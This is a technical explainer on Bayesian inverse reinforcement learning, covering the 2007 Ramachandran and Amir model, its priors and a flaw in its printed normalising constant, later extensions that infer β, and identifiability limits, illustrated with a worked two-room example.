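# Bayesian and multi-task inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a probability distribution over reward functions

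## Inferring rewards from behaviour: the problem and its vocabulary

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals, expressed as a reward function, from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Those algorithms returned a single reward function, while the method in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) returned a probability distribution over reward functions. In 2011, Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf extended the Bayesian approach to learning many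 reward functions together, for example one for each of several people doing the same job.

Inferring rewards from behaviour is appealing partly because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of cars merging on a busy freeway. A designer might award a point for every action that brings the cars' speeds closer together, but this leaves out other aspects of a good merge, such as keeping a safe distance from the car behind. Each addition requires another round of tuning. Recordings of real drivers merging already exist, which makes inferring a reward function from them an attractive alternative.

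### Environments, rewards and values

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The transition probability T(s′|s,a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses "environment" in this sense, with the reward left out. Adding a reward function gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.

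A reward function r assigns a number to each state. Some authors assign one to each pair of state and action, but Ramachandran and Amir keep to states, on the grounds that an observer usually knows little about the worth of individual actions and would overfit. A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects the discounted return

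r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The best achievable value is V*(s). For decisions a finer quantity is more useful: the optimal Q-value Q*(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. The two fit together in the Bellman equation:

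Q*(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V*(s′), where V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a)

The value of an action, Q*, is the reward of the current state plus the discounted average value of the next state, assuming optimal choices afterwards. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in every state.

One example is a building with three states: a hall, a left room and a right room. The hall offers two actions, left and right, and each always leads to the room of that name. Both rooms are absorbing, meaning that an agent who enters one never leaves and collects its reward at every step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward function consists of three numbers, r(hall), r(left) and r(right).

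Start with the left room. Its value is its own reward plus 0.9 times the same value again:

V*(left) = r(left) + 0.9 V*(left), so V*(left) = r(left) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 r(left)

Putting this into the Bellman equation for the hall gives

Q*(hall, left) = r(hall) + 0.9 × 10 r(left) = r(hall) + 9 r(left)

and by the same steps Q*(hall, right) = r(hall) + 9 r(right). The gap between the two actions is 9 [r(left) − r(right)]. The reward of the hall has dropped out, since the agent collects it whichever way it goes.

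### The inverse problem

In Russell's formulation, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The observer must use these to determine which reward function the agent is optimising. As Amin and Singh point out, most later researchers worked with one fixed environment, and much of the ambiguity in their answers comes from this restriction.

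Ng and Russell assumed that the agent, called the demonstrator here and the "expert" in most papers, behaves optimally, and asked which reward functions would make its behaviour optimal. Two of their algorithms start from the demonstrator's whole policy. Another needs only demonstrations, meaning recorded sequences of states and the actions taken in them.

For a fully known policy there is an exact test. In Amin and Singh's restatement, a policy π that picks one action per state is optimal for a reward function if and only if, for every action a,

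(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here r is a column of rewards, one per state, and I is the identity matrix. T_a is the table of transition probabilities for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and T_π is the table for one that follows the policy. The values under a policy satisfy V = r + γT_π V, which rearranges to V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ r, so the right-hand part of the expression is the column of values. Each row then compares the average value of the states that the policy's own action leads to with the average value of the states that action a would lead to. The policy is optimal when no action gives a higher average than the policy's own action in any state.

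These conditions are all linear in r, so the reward functions that fit the behaviour fill a region with flat sides. For a demonstrator who always goes left in the two-room building, the conditions reduce to r(left) ≥ r(right). If each reward can be anywhere between −1 and 1, this inequality rules out half of the candidates, and watching the same optimal demonstrator for another thousand runs rules out no more.

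### Learning the reward and learning to act

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two purposes for inferring a reward function: reward learning and apprenticeship learning. In reward learning, the reward function is itself the object of interest. For example, a biologist may want to model an animal's goals, or the designer of a poker program may want to know how much an opponent cares about money and which hands the opponent prefers.

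Economists have pursued the same aim for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the connection in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been high and has varied so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same consumers would behave under other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars while raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

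In apprenticeship learning, the learner infers the demonstrator's reward function and uses it to plan its own policy. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on this function improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

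A learner who only wants to act could skip the reward and copy the policy directly. This method, called behavioural cloning, trains a predictor to map each recorded state to the demonstrator's action. It is simpler than inferring the reward and usually faster, since the learner never has to solve a planning problem. The objection to it, which Arora and Doshi trace to Russell, is that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward function intact. Suppose a builder swaps the two doors, so that the action left now leads to the right room. A clone still takes the action left and ends up in the wrong room every time. A learner who inferred r(left) > r(right) plans again with the new transition probabilities and takes the action right.

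*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a worked example of the same failure, in which a policy transferred unchanged to a new environment produced "quite meaningless behaviors".

Inferring the reward does not always work better than imitating the behaviour directly, though. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) describes a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin. Estimating the reward mostly added error, and direct imitation did better, when the true reward was complicated and the environment stayed fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning did clearly better when the reward was simple or sparse, or when the experimenters disturbed the transition probabilities. In later work, the same group found that it could also do better with complicated rewards, given a good representation of the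 reward and the transitions.

### Why one answer is not enough

A reward function that is the same in every state is consistent with any observed behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. In the two-room building, for example, rewards of 1 everywhere give both actions a Q* of 10. Amin and Singh note that no number of further experiments can rule out a constant reward. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

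Reward functions with quite different meanings can also fit the same actions, so the ambiguity remains even if the earlier cases are dismissed as trivial or as a matter of units. Ramachandran and Amir draw a small environment in which the demonstrator keeps returning to state s₁ and taking an action that leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The reward might be in s₁, or it might be in s₂ or s₃, with s₁ a good place from which to try to reach it.

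The table gives three reward functions for the two-room building. For each, it shows the optimal choice in the original building, in one with the doors swapped, and in one where the hall has a third action, stay.

| r(hall), r(left), r(right) | Original building | Doors swapped | Hall with "stay" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | go to the left room | go to the left room | go to the left room |
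| 0, 0, −1 | go to the left room | go to the left room | stay, or go to the left room |
| 5, 1, 0 | go to the left room | go to the left room | stay |

The three demonstrators have different reward functions but behave identically in the original building. The first likes the left room, the second dislikes the right room, and the third would stay in the hall if the building allowed it. For the third, staying forever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, while leaving by the left door is worth 5 + 9 = 14. If the doors are swapped, a learner using any of the three reward functions still goes to the correct room. The choice among them matters a great deal once the learner can stay in the hall.

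Adams and colleagues write that a learned reward function is independent of the environment's dynamics. This is true of the demonstrator's actual reward, but not necessarily of an estimate of it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an inferred reward transfers only to environments whose dynamics overlap sufficiently with the original's in what they allow an observer to identify about the reward.

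The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces inverse reinforcement learning by warning that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not fix a unique answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with recognising in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

### Choosing one reward, or weighing them all

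Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences of their own. Parr's lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), go through the construction. The optimality conditions alone give a linear programme with nothing to maximise, and zero reward everywhere solves it. Ng and Russell therefore maximised a margin, the gap in Q-value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one, summed over all states. Scaling up the rewards widens this gap without limit, so they capped the absolute value of each reward at R_max. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, to favour reward functions that are zero in most states.

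In the two-room building only the hall offers a real choice, and the programme maximises

9 [r(left) − r(right)] − λ [|r(hall)| + |r(left)| + |r(right)|]

For any λ below 9, the solution is r(left) = R_max, r(right) = −R_max and r(hall) = 0. For any λ above 9, the penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is zero everywhere. The demonstrator only went left. The conclusion that it dislikes the right room exactly as much as it likes the left one comes entirely from the margin and the cap, and the hall's reward of zero comes from the penalty. If λ is small enough, this doesn't matter to a learner who wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same building, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about, or who plans to add a way to stay in the hall.

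Ramachandran and Amir's alternative is to keep every candidate reward function and give each a probability. Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for revising such probabilities in the light of evidence. With D for the demonstrations, it reads

P(r|D) = P(D|r) P(r) / P(D)

The prior P(r) is the probability of the reward function r before the observer has seen any behaviour. The likelihood P(D|r) is the probability that a demonstrator with reward function r would have produced the demonstrations D. Their product, divided by a constant P(D) that makes the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior P(r|D). Strictly, the prior and posterior are probability densities, because rewards vary continuously. The observer still makes assumptions about which rewards are plausible, but now has to state them in the prior.

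The rule does not remove the ambiguity. If two reward functions give the demonstrations the same likelihood, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however much data arrives. All three functions in the table give the same gap of 9 between going left and going right, so a likelihood that depends only on that gap can never distinguish them in the original building. The observer does gain a posterior that still contains all three, whereas the linear programme returned one reward function and discarded the rest.

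To use the rule, the observer needs a likelihood, which is a model of how a demonstrator's rewards lead to actions. Assuming that the demonstrator always acts optimally makes the inference brittle, because a single mistake can override all the other evidence. If a demonstrator goes left ninety-nine times and right once, both actions are optimal only under reward functions that value the two rooms equally, so the observer can no longer infer a preference for the left room. Ramachandran and Amir instead made actions with higher Q* exponentially more probable, but not certain.

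## The 2007 model: prior, likelihood and posterior over rewards

To turn that idea into a likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the demonstrator. First, it tries to maximise its total reward, so it doesn't explore by trying actions at random. Second, its policy is stationary, so the probability of each action in a given state doesn't depend on what happened before. Both assumptions hold for an agent that has finished learning in the environment, but not for one that is still learning, because it explores and its policy changes with experience.

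Stationarity is their ground for treating the observed actions as independent once the reward function is given. The probability of a whole demonstration is then a product with one factor for each step:

P(D|r) = P(a₁|s₁,r) × P(a₂|s₂,r) × … × P(aₖ|sₖ,r)

The order of the steps does not matter, and neither do gaps in the record. The observer does not need the demonstrator's whole policy, which Ng and Russell's first two algorithms required. The observer can also add the actions of a second demonstrator who shares the same reward function, by multiplying in their likelihoods.

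### The Boltzmann likelihood

Each factor in the product follows the Boltzmann likelihood:

P(a|s,r) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available in the state and makes the probabilities add up to one. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a state with a given energy. β corresponds to one divided by the temperature. Ramachandran and Amir offer little justification for the exponential except that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with.

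Under this rule, each extra unit of Q* multiplies the odds of an action by e^β. In the two-room building the reward of the hall cancels, leaving

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−9β [r(left) − r(right)]))

If the left room is worth 1 and the right room 0, a demonstrator goes left 54 percent of the time with β = 0.02, 86 percent with β = 0.2, and 99.99 percent with β = 1.

### A posterior worked by hand

Suppose β = 0.2 and r(hall) = 0, and the observer considers four reward functions equally likely beforehand. The demonstrator goes left three times in a row. The observer cubes the probability of going left under each reward function, then divides by the total of the four results, 0.885. (The equal priors cancel.)

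| r(left), r(right) | Probability of going left once | Probability of going left three times | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.858 | 0.632 | 0.714 |
| 0, 1 | 0.142 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.141 |

After three choices of left, a preference for the right room is very unlikely, but indifference is still plausible, because an indifferent demonstrator would go left three times in a row one time in eight. After ten choices of left, the probability of (1,0) would be 0.991. The two indifferent reward functions remain equally probable however many choices the observer sees.

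The demonstrator who goes left ninety-nine times and right once by mistake is no longer a problem, because a preference for the left room makes that record more than 10²² times as probable as indifference does.

### A normalising constant that is not constant

The posterior that Ramachandran and Amir printed is not quite the one in the table. In their formula for a single action, the denominator appears only as a symbol, Zᵢ, which they never spell out. When they multiply the steps together and apply Bayes' rule, they collect everything except the exponential and the prior into one constant, Z′:

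P(r|D) = (1/Z′) exp(β Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) P(r)

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" says that the normalizer Z′ is hard to compute but isn't needed, because the sampling method uses only the ratio of the posterior at two reward functions. However, Z′ would cancel from that ratio only if it were the same for every reward function, and it is not.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the likelihood out in full, including the state transition probabilities. These probabilities and P(D) do not depend on the reward, so they cancel. The sum over actions has to stay because it contains Q*, which changes with the reward function.

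In the worked example, the sum over actions is e^1.8 + 1 ≈ 7.05 for (1,0) and for (0,1), but 12.10 for (1,1) and 2 for (0,0). Leaving it out gives these results after three choices of left:

| r(left), r(right) | exp(β Σ Q*) | Posterior from the printed formula | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 221.4 | 0.498 | 0.714 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 1, 1 | 221.4 | 0.498 | 0.141 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.141 |

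Taken literally, the printed formula scores a reward function only by the value of the actions the demonstrator chose, not by the value of the alternatives. If the demonstrator always chooses the left room, a preference for left and an equal liking for both rooms get the same score, no matter how many choices are observed. With ninety-nine choices of left and one of right, the result is worse, because the reward function that values both rooms equally, (1,1), gets a probability of 0.858, and the one that favors left, (1,0), gets only 0.142.

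Something similar happens when the rewards vary continuously. After three choices of left, the exponential is exp(0.6 r(hall) + 5.4 r(left)). This expression omits the reward of the right room, so the observer learns nothing about that room if the prior treats the rewards as independent. Because the expression includes the reward of the hall, the observer concludes that the hall is probably pleasant, although nothing in the behaviour supports this.

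The denominator prevents a reward function from getting a higher likelihood just by raising the return of every trajectory. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats the related problem of inferring what a designer meant from the reward function the designer wrote, describes this normalising constant as a form of calibration. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same point about actions, stating that the likelihood is higher for rewards under which the demonstrator's actions have higher Q-values than the alternatives.

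In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) showed that an observer can safely ignore the constant if it has the same value for every candidate reward function. Their model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories of a robot arm, but the same reasoning applies here. The constant is equal for (1,0) and (0,1), so the printed formula still gives the correct odds of 221 to 1 between them. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights of fixed overall length, they state that the constant is the same for every reward only if the feature totals of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, which is seldom true of real tasks.

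Hoegerman and Losey give the example of a robot learning whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. Every angle scores between about −12.9 and −5 under the "horizontal" reward function, and between about −1.6 and 0 under the "vertical" one. A robot that ignores the normalizing constant compares these raw scores, so it favours "vertical" even when the person holds the cup level, and it becomes certain as β grows. Hoegerman and Losey also simulated 100 people teaching each of three physical tasks, with three demonstrations per person. Ignoring the constant gave the least accurate rewards in all three tasks.

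Ramachandran and Amir's proof of how quickly their sampler converges depends on the error in the 2007 formula, because it sets the logarithm of the posterior equal to β Σ Q* and explicitly drops the constant. On its own, the formula might be only loose notation, since Zᵢ can stand for the correct sum.

Most later work uses the normalised likelihood, which includes a sum over actions. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), attribute this form to the 2007 paper without comment, as do Bajgar and colleagues. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses it. Mandyam, Li and colleagues, in *KD-BIRL* (2023), describe the original likelihood only as proportional to the exponential. The missing sum does not affect their method, because they replace that likelihood with an estimate built from other tasks whose rewards are known.

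### What each prior assumes

The worked example used four candidates with equal prior probabilities. With a continuous range of rewards, the observer has to choose a prior, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest several. In most of them, the rewards of different states are independent draws from one distribution. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond what the observer knows.

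The simplest prior is uniform, with every reward between −R_max and R_max equally likely. The 2007 paper also suggests a flat prior over all real numbers, which avoids choosing a limit. But adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the action probabilities unchanged, so the posterior is as flat in that direction as the prior, and no amount of data can make its integral finite.

If most states are unremarkable, with rewards near zero, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or a Laplace prior:

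Gaussian: P(r(s)) ∝ exp(−r(s)² / 2σ²)

Laplace: P(r(s)) ∝ exp(−|r(s)| / 2σ)

The Gaussian and Laplace priors both peak at zero, and σ sets how far rewards typically are from zero. The Gaussian density falls exponentially with the square of the reward, so it makes very large rewards much rarer than the Laplace prior does. The printed Laplace density integrates to 2 instead of 1, but this is harmless because the extra factor is the same for every reward function.

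The difference between these priors matters when behaviour doesn't distinguish between reward functions. For example, the earlier demonstrators with rewards (0, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) for the hall, left room and right room behave the same way, so the relative probability of their rewards depends only on the prior. A uniform prior with R_max of at least 5 makes them equally probable. With a standard deviation of 1, a Laplace prior makes the second about 1,200 times less probable than the first, and a Gaussian prior about 270,000 times less.

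"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta distribution for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones. With x = r(s)/R_max, its density is proportional to 1/√(x(1−x)), which is high near 0 and near R_max and low in between. But this density is symmetric, with about 20 percent of states in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20 percent in the highest tenth, so it describes an environment with as many high-reward states as low-reward ones. A Beta distribution with unequal exponents would fit planning problems better.

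The last of their priors drops independence. They had in mind adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked, together with the agent's position. States that differ in a single fact often have similar rewards. Once the agent has picked up the treasure, for example, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. To express this they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to align:

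P(r) ∝ exp(−J Σ r(s)r(s′) − H Σ r(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J controls how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts all the rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. Evidence about one state then spreads to the states around it, which cannot happen under an independent prior.

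An experiment by Choi and Kim indicates how much the prior matters. They ran the Bayesian method on grid worlds divided into regions, drawing one reward weight per region from a Gaussian distribution, and supplied ten demonstrations of fifty steps each. In a grid of 24 by 24 cells with 36 regions, the distance between the estimated and true weights was 3.27 under a uniform prior and 0.86 under the Gaussian prior that had generated the weights. The correct prior also cut the error by a factor of about four in the three other set-ups they report. But the policies planned from the estimates were better with the correct prior in only two of the four set-ups, and worse in the other two.

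An informative prior can also do harm if it is wrong. Mandyam and colleagues cite earlier statistical work warning that it may bias the estimate or make it less sensitive to new demonstrations.

### Ng and Russell's algorithm as a most probable reward

Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 2 connects their model to the linear programme in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with its margin and penalty on large rewards. According to the theorem, if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and completely known, the linear programme returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

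The reason becomes clearer after taking logarithms, which turn the product in Bayes' rule into a sum:

log P(r|D) = log P(D|r) + log P(r) + constant

For a Laplace prior, log P(r) is −(1/2σ) Σ |r(s)| plus a constant. This is Ng and Russell's penalty, with a small σ corresponding to a large λ. Their preference for small rewards, which had looked arbitrary, is therefore equivalent to a belief that most states have rewards near zero. The log-likelihood takes the place of the margin in their objective.

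The second half of the correspondence is weaker, because Ramachandran and Amir left out the proof for lack of space and their printed posterior does not reproduce the linear programme's answer in the two-room building. If the observer sees the demonstrator's action once in each of the three states, which specifies the whole policy, the printed log-likelihood is β [r(hall) + 19 r(left) + 10 r(right)] plus a constant. If the penalty is weak, the most probable reward function then sets all three rewards to R_max. Ng and Russell added the margin to avoid constant rewards like this one.

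The normalised likelihood does better. After n choices of left, its logarithm is −n log(1 + exp(−9β [r(left) − r(right)])), which rises as the gap between the rooms widens. With enough observations it outweighs the penalty, and the most probable reward function is R_max for the left room, −R_max for the right room and 0 for the hall. The linear programme with a small λ gives the same answer here, but the two methods can differ in larger environments. The linear programme adds up the margins in all states, so a large margin in one state can make up for small ones elsewhere, whereas the normalised log-likelihood flattens out once an action is nearly certain.

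Choi and Kim extended the idea by letting both the prior and the measure of fit vary. They showed that several other algorithms of the time also amount to finding a most probable reward. For instance, maximum-margin planning corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues corresponds to a uniform one.

Ramachandran and Amir did not recommend the most probable reward, because a posterior over rewards often has several separate peaks and the highest may represent the rest poorly. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, and the posterior median minimises expected absolute error. In the worked example, the mean is 0.86 for the left room and 0.14 for the right. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an apprentice planning in the same environment needs only the posterior mean. Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward. They argue that the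 mean can conflict with the demonstrator's behaviour because it averages over many reward functions that do.

### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, drawing the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They used two kinds of simulated demonstrator, both deliberately imperfect. The first learned by Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error, but they kept it from fully converging on the optimal policy. The second planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than it needed. Neither chose its actions by the Boltzmann rule, so the model was somewhat wrong about both.

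The Bayesian method used a uniform prior and sampled from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. Ramachandran and Amir compared the two methods on the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and on the value lost by an apprentice that planned with the estimate. In their plots, the Bayesian method did substantially better on both measures with both demonstrators.

The second result is more convincing, because measuring distance from the true rewards favoured the Bayesian method. The posterior mean is designed to minimise squared error, while a linear programme tends to push rewards to the cap or to zero. The comparison also disadvantaged Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes an optimal demonstrator but was never given one.

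The 2007 paper also checked its computed posterior in a small environment with 16 states. The researchers generated many reward functions, kept those that led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and compared them with samples from the computed posterior. This applies Bayes' rule by brute force, which is feasible only in a small environment. The two sets of points looked very similar on scatter plots of the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states, but the check covered only those two states and included no numerical measure of agreement.

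"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the Ising prior on adventure games, generated by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior recovered the rewards more accurately than either the uniform or the Gaussian prior. This supports the idea that knowledge about a domain can make up for having few observations of behaviour, though the prior was designed with such games in mind.

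In his doctoral thesis, *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran (2011) reported successful applications of the method to computer games and robot manipulation. He also mentioned a recent comparison in which it was the best general algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning. A paper from the same year was much less favourable.

### Inferring β and the policy as well

That paper was by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the exponential term in the 2007 posterior an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. Their remedy was to model the demonstrator's policy explicitly. The observer starts with a prior over reward functions and, for each reward function, a second prior over the policies that a demonstrator with those rewards might follow. The likelihood of a reward function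 is then an average over policies:

P(D|r) = ∫ π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₖ|sₖ) dψ(π|r)

Here ψ(π|r) is the prior over policies for a demonstrator with reward function r. The observed actions are independent given the policy, but they are no longer independent given only the reward.

In principle, any link between rewards and policies works. For their experiments, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restricted the demonstrator to Boltzmann policies with the proper sum in the denominator. The reward function and β together determine the policy, so a prior over policies amounts to a prior over β. Ramachandran and Amir had shown β as a variable in their model diagram but treated it as a known number for simplicity. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gave β a gamma prior over positive values, with a mean of 1. The result is a joint posterior over rewards and policies.

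Their approach can be applied to the two-room building by keeping the four equally likely reward functions and letting β be either 0.2 or 1 with equal probability. After three choices of left, the probability that β = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.59, since such consistent behaviour suggests a reliable demonstrator. If the demonstrator then goes right, it falls to 0.37. The probability of (1,0) is then 0.26, and the two indifferent reward functions have probability 0.37 each. An observer certain that β = 1 would have given (1,0) a probability of only 0.001, because a reliable demonstrator with that reward function would almost never go right. An observer unsure of β gives it more probability because the demonstrator may have been careless.

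The example is simple because each reward is either 0 or 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards. In general, β and the rewards enter the likelihood only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the action probabilities the same. We therefore can't distinguish a careful demonstrator with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences using the data alone, and which one the posterior favors depends on the priors over β and the rewards.

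Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their method on random environments and random mazes, averaging over 100 runs. They compared it with Ng and Russell's linear programme, their own implementation of the 2007 method, and a game-theoretic algorithm by Syed and Schapire. Each method estimated a reward function from the same demonstrations, and an apprentice then acted optimally for that estimate. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis measured how much value the apprentice lost under the demonstrator's true rewards.

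The apprentice using the simpler sampler consistently did better than its demonstrator. This is possible because the demonstrator makes mistakes that the apprentice can avoid. In the two-room building with rewards (1,0) and β = 0.2, the demonstrator earns an average of 7.7, while an apprentice who works out which room is better earns 9 every time. On average, the other three methods did no better than the demonstrator. The 2007 method made only small improvements on its starting reward function.

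These results favour the new model, but they don't show which of its features made the difference. The simulated demonstrators followed exactly the Boltzmann rule that the new model assumes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blamed the 2007 method's poor performance on its restrictive prior. But as they describe it, the method accepts or rejects a new reward function by comparing only the exponentials, without the sum over actions. A sampler built that way favours rewards that give everything a high value, so the missing sum may explain at least part of the gap.

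## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

More demonstrations cannot remove the trade-off between β and the size of the rewards. Statisticians study such limits as problems of identifiability. The general definitions in Florens and Simoni (2021), *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, apply directly to rewards. Two reward functions are observationally equivalent if they give every possible set of demonstrations the same probability. A quantity computed from the reward function is identifiable if it has the same value for all observationally equivalent reward functions. In the two-room building with a known β, the difference r(left) − r(right) is identifiable, but the reward of the hall is not.

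An identifiable quantity can still be hard to learn when data are scarce. With β = 1, the demonstrator goes right about once in 8,100 runs if the left room is worth 1 more than the right room, and about once in 66 million runs if the left room is worth 2 more. An observer who has seen a few hundred runs, all to the left, has almost no way to tell these cases apart, but one who has seen a hundred thousand runs can do so easily. More runs would not help the observer learn the reward of the hall, because it is not identifiable.

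Cao and colleagues separate these difficulties by splitting the problem into two steps. The observer first estimates the demonstrator's policy from how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. These frequencies converge to the policy's action probabilities, so enough data reveal the policy exactly. The observer then infers the reward from the policy. This second step involves no sampling error, so more data cannot resolve any ambiguity that remains.

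### One policy, many rewards

Cao and colleagues' main theorem for a single environment concerns the second step. It assumes that the observer knows the environment, β and the whole policy, and that the policy gives every action a non-zero probability. The demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (entropy regularisation). Its best policy follows the Boltzmann rule, except that the value of a state is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)). Rewards may depend on the action as well as the state.

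Now pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. According to the theorem, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Under the Boltzmann rule, (1/β) log π(a|s) is the Q-value of the action minus the value of the state, and the Q-value is the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives the formula above. It is harder to show that v is the value function for this reward. Cao and colleagues consider the gap between v and the true value. At the state where the gap is smallest, it is at least γ times an average of the gaps at the next states. Since γ is below 1, the smallest gap cannot be negative. By the same argument, the largest gap cannot be positive, so the gap is zero everywhere.

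Counting the unknowns also shows that a policy does not fully determine the reward function. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves n numbers free. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, the full policy provides 300 independent probabilities, while the reward function has 400 values, so 100 remain free.

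In the two-room building the free numbers are v(hall), v(left) and v(right). Suppose β = 0.2 and the demonstrator goes left 86 percent of the time. Setting v(left) = 10, v(right) = 0 and v(hall) = 9.76 gives the familiar reward function, 1 for the left-hand room and 0 elsewhere. Setting all three to zero gives no reward for either room, but −0.76 for the action left and −9.76 for the action right. These rewards are just the logarithm of the policy divided by β. Both reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. But if the builder swaps the doors, a learner who plans with the second one still takes the action left and ends up in the right-hand room, as a behavioural clone would.

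Inferring a reward function does not by itself give a learner the advantage over cloning that makes inverse reinforcement learning attractive. Cao and colleagues describe a constant v as the assumption that the demonstrator is myopic, caring only about the immediate reward. They argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly make this assumption.

### The same freedom in the 2007 likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood uses the ordinary Q*, with a true maximum in place of the smoothed one, so the theorem does not apply to it word for word. Its free directions are the same, however. Take any function c of the state and change the reward to

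r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) c(s′)

This change is called potential shaping. Two lines show that it has no effect on the action probabilities:

r′(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) max_b [Q*(s′,b) + c(s′)] = Q*(s,a) + c(s)

exp(β[Q*(s,a) + c(s)]) / Σ_b exp(β[Q*(s,b) + c(s)]) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

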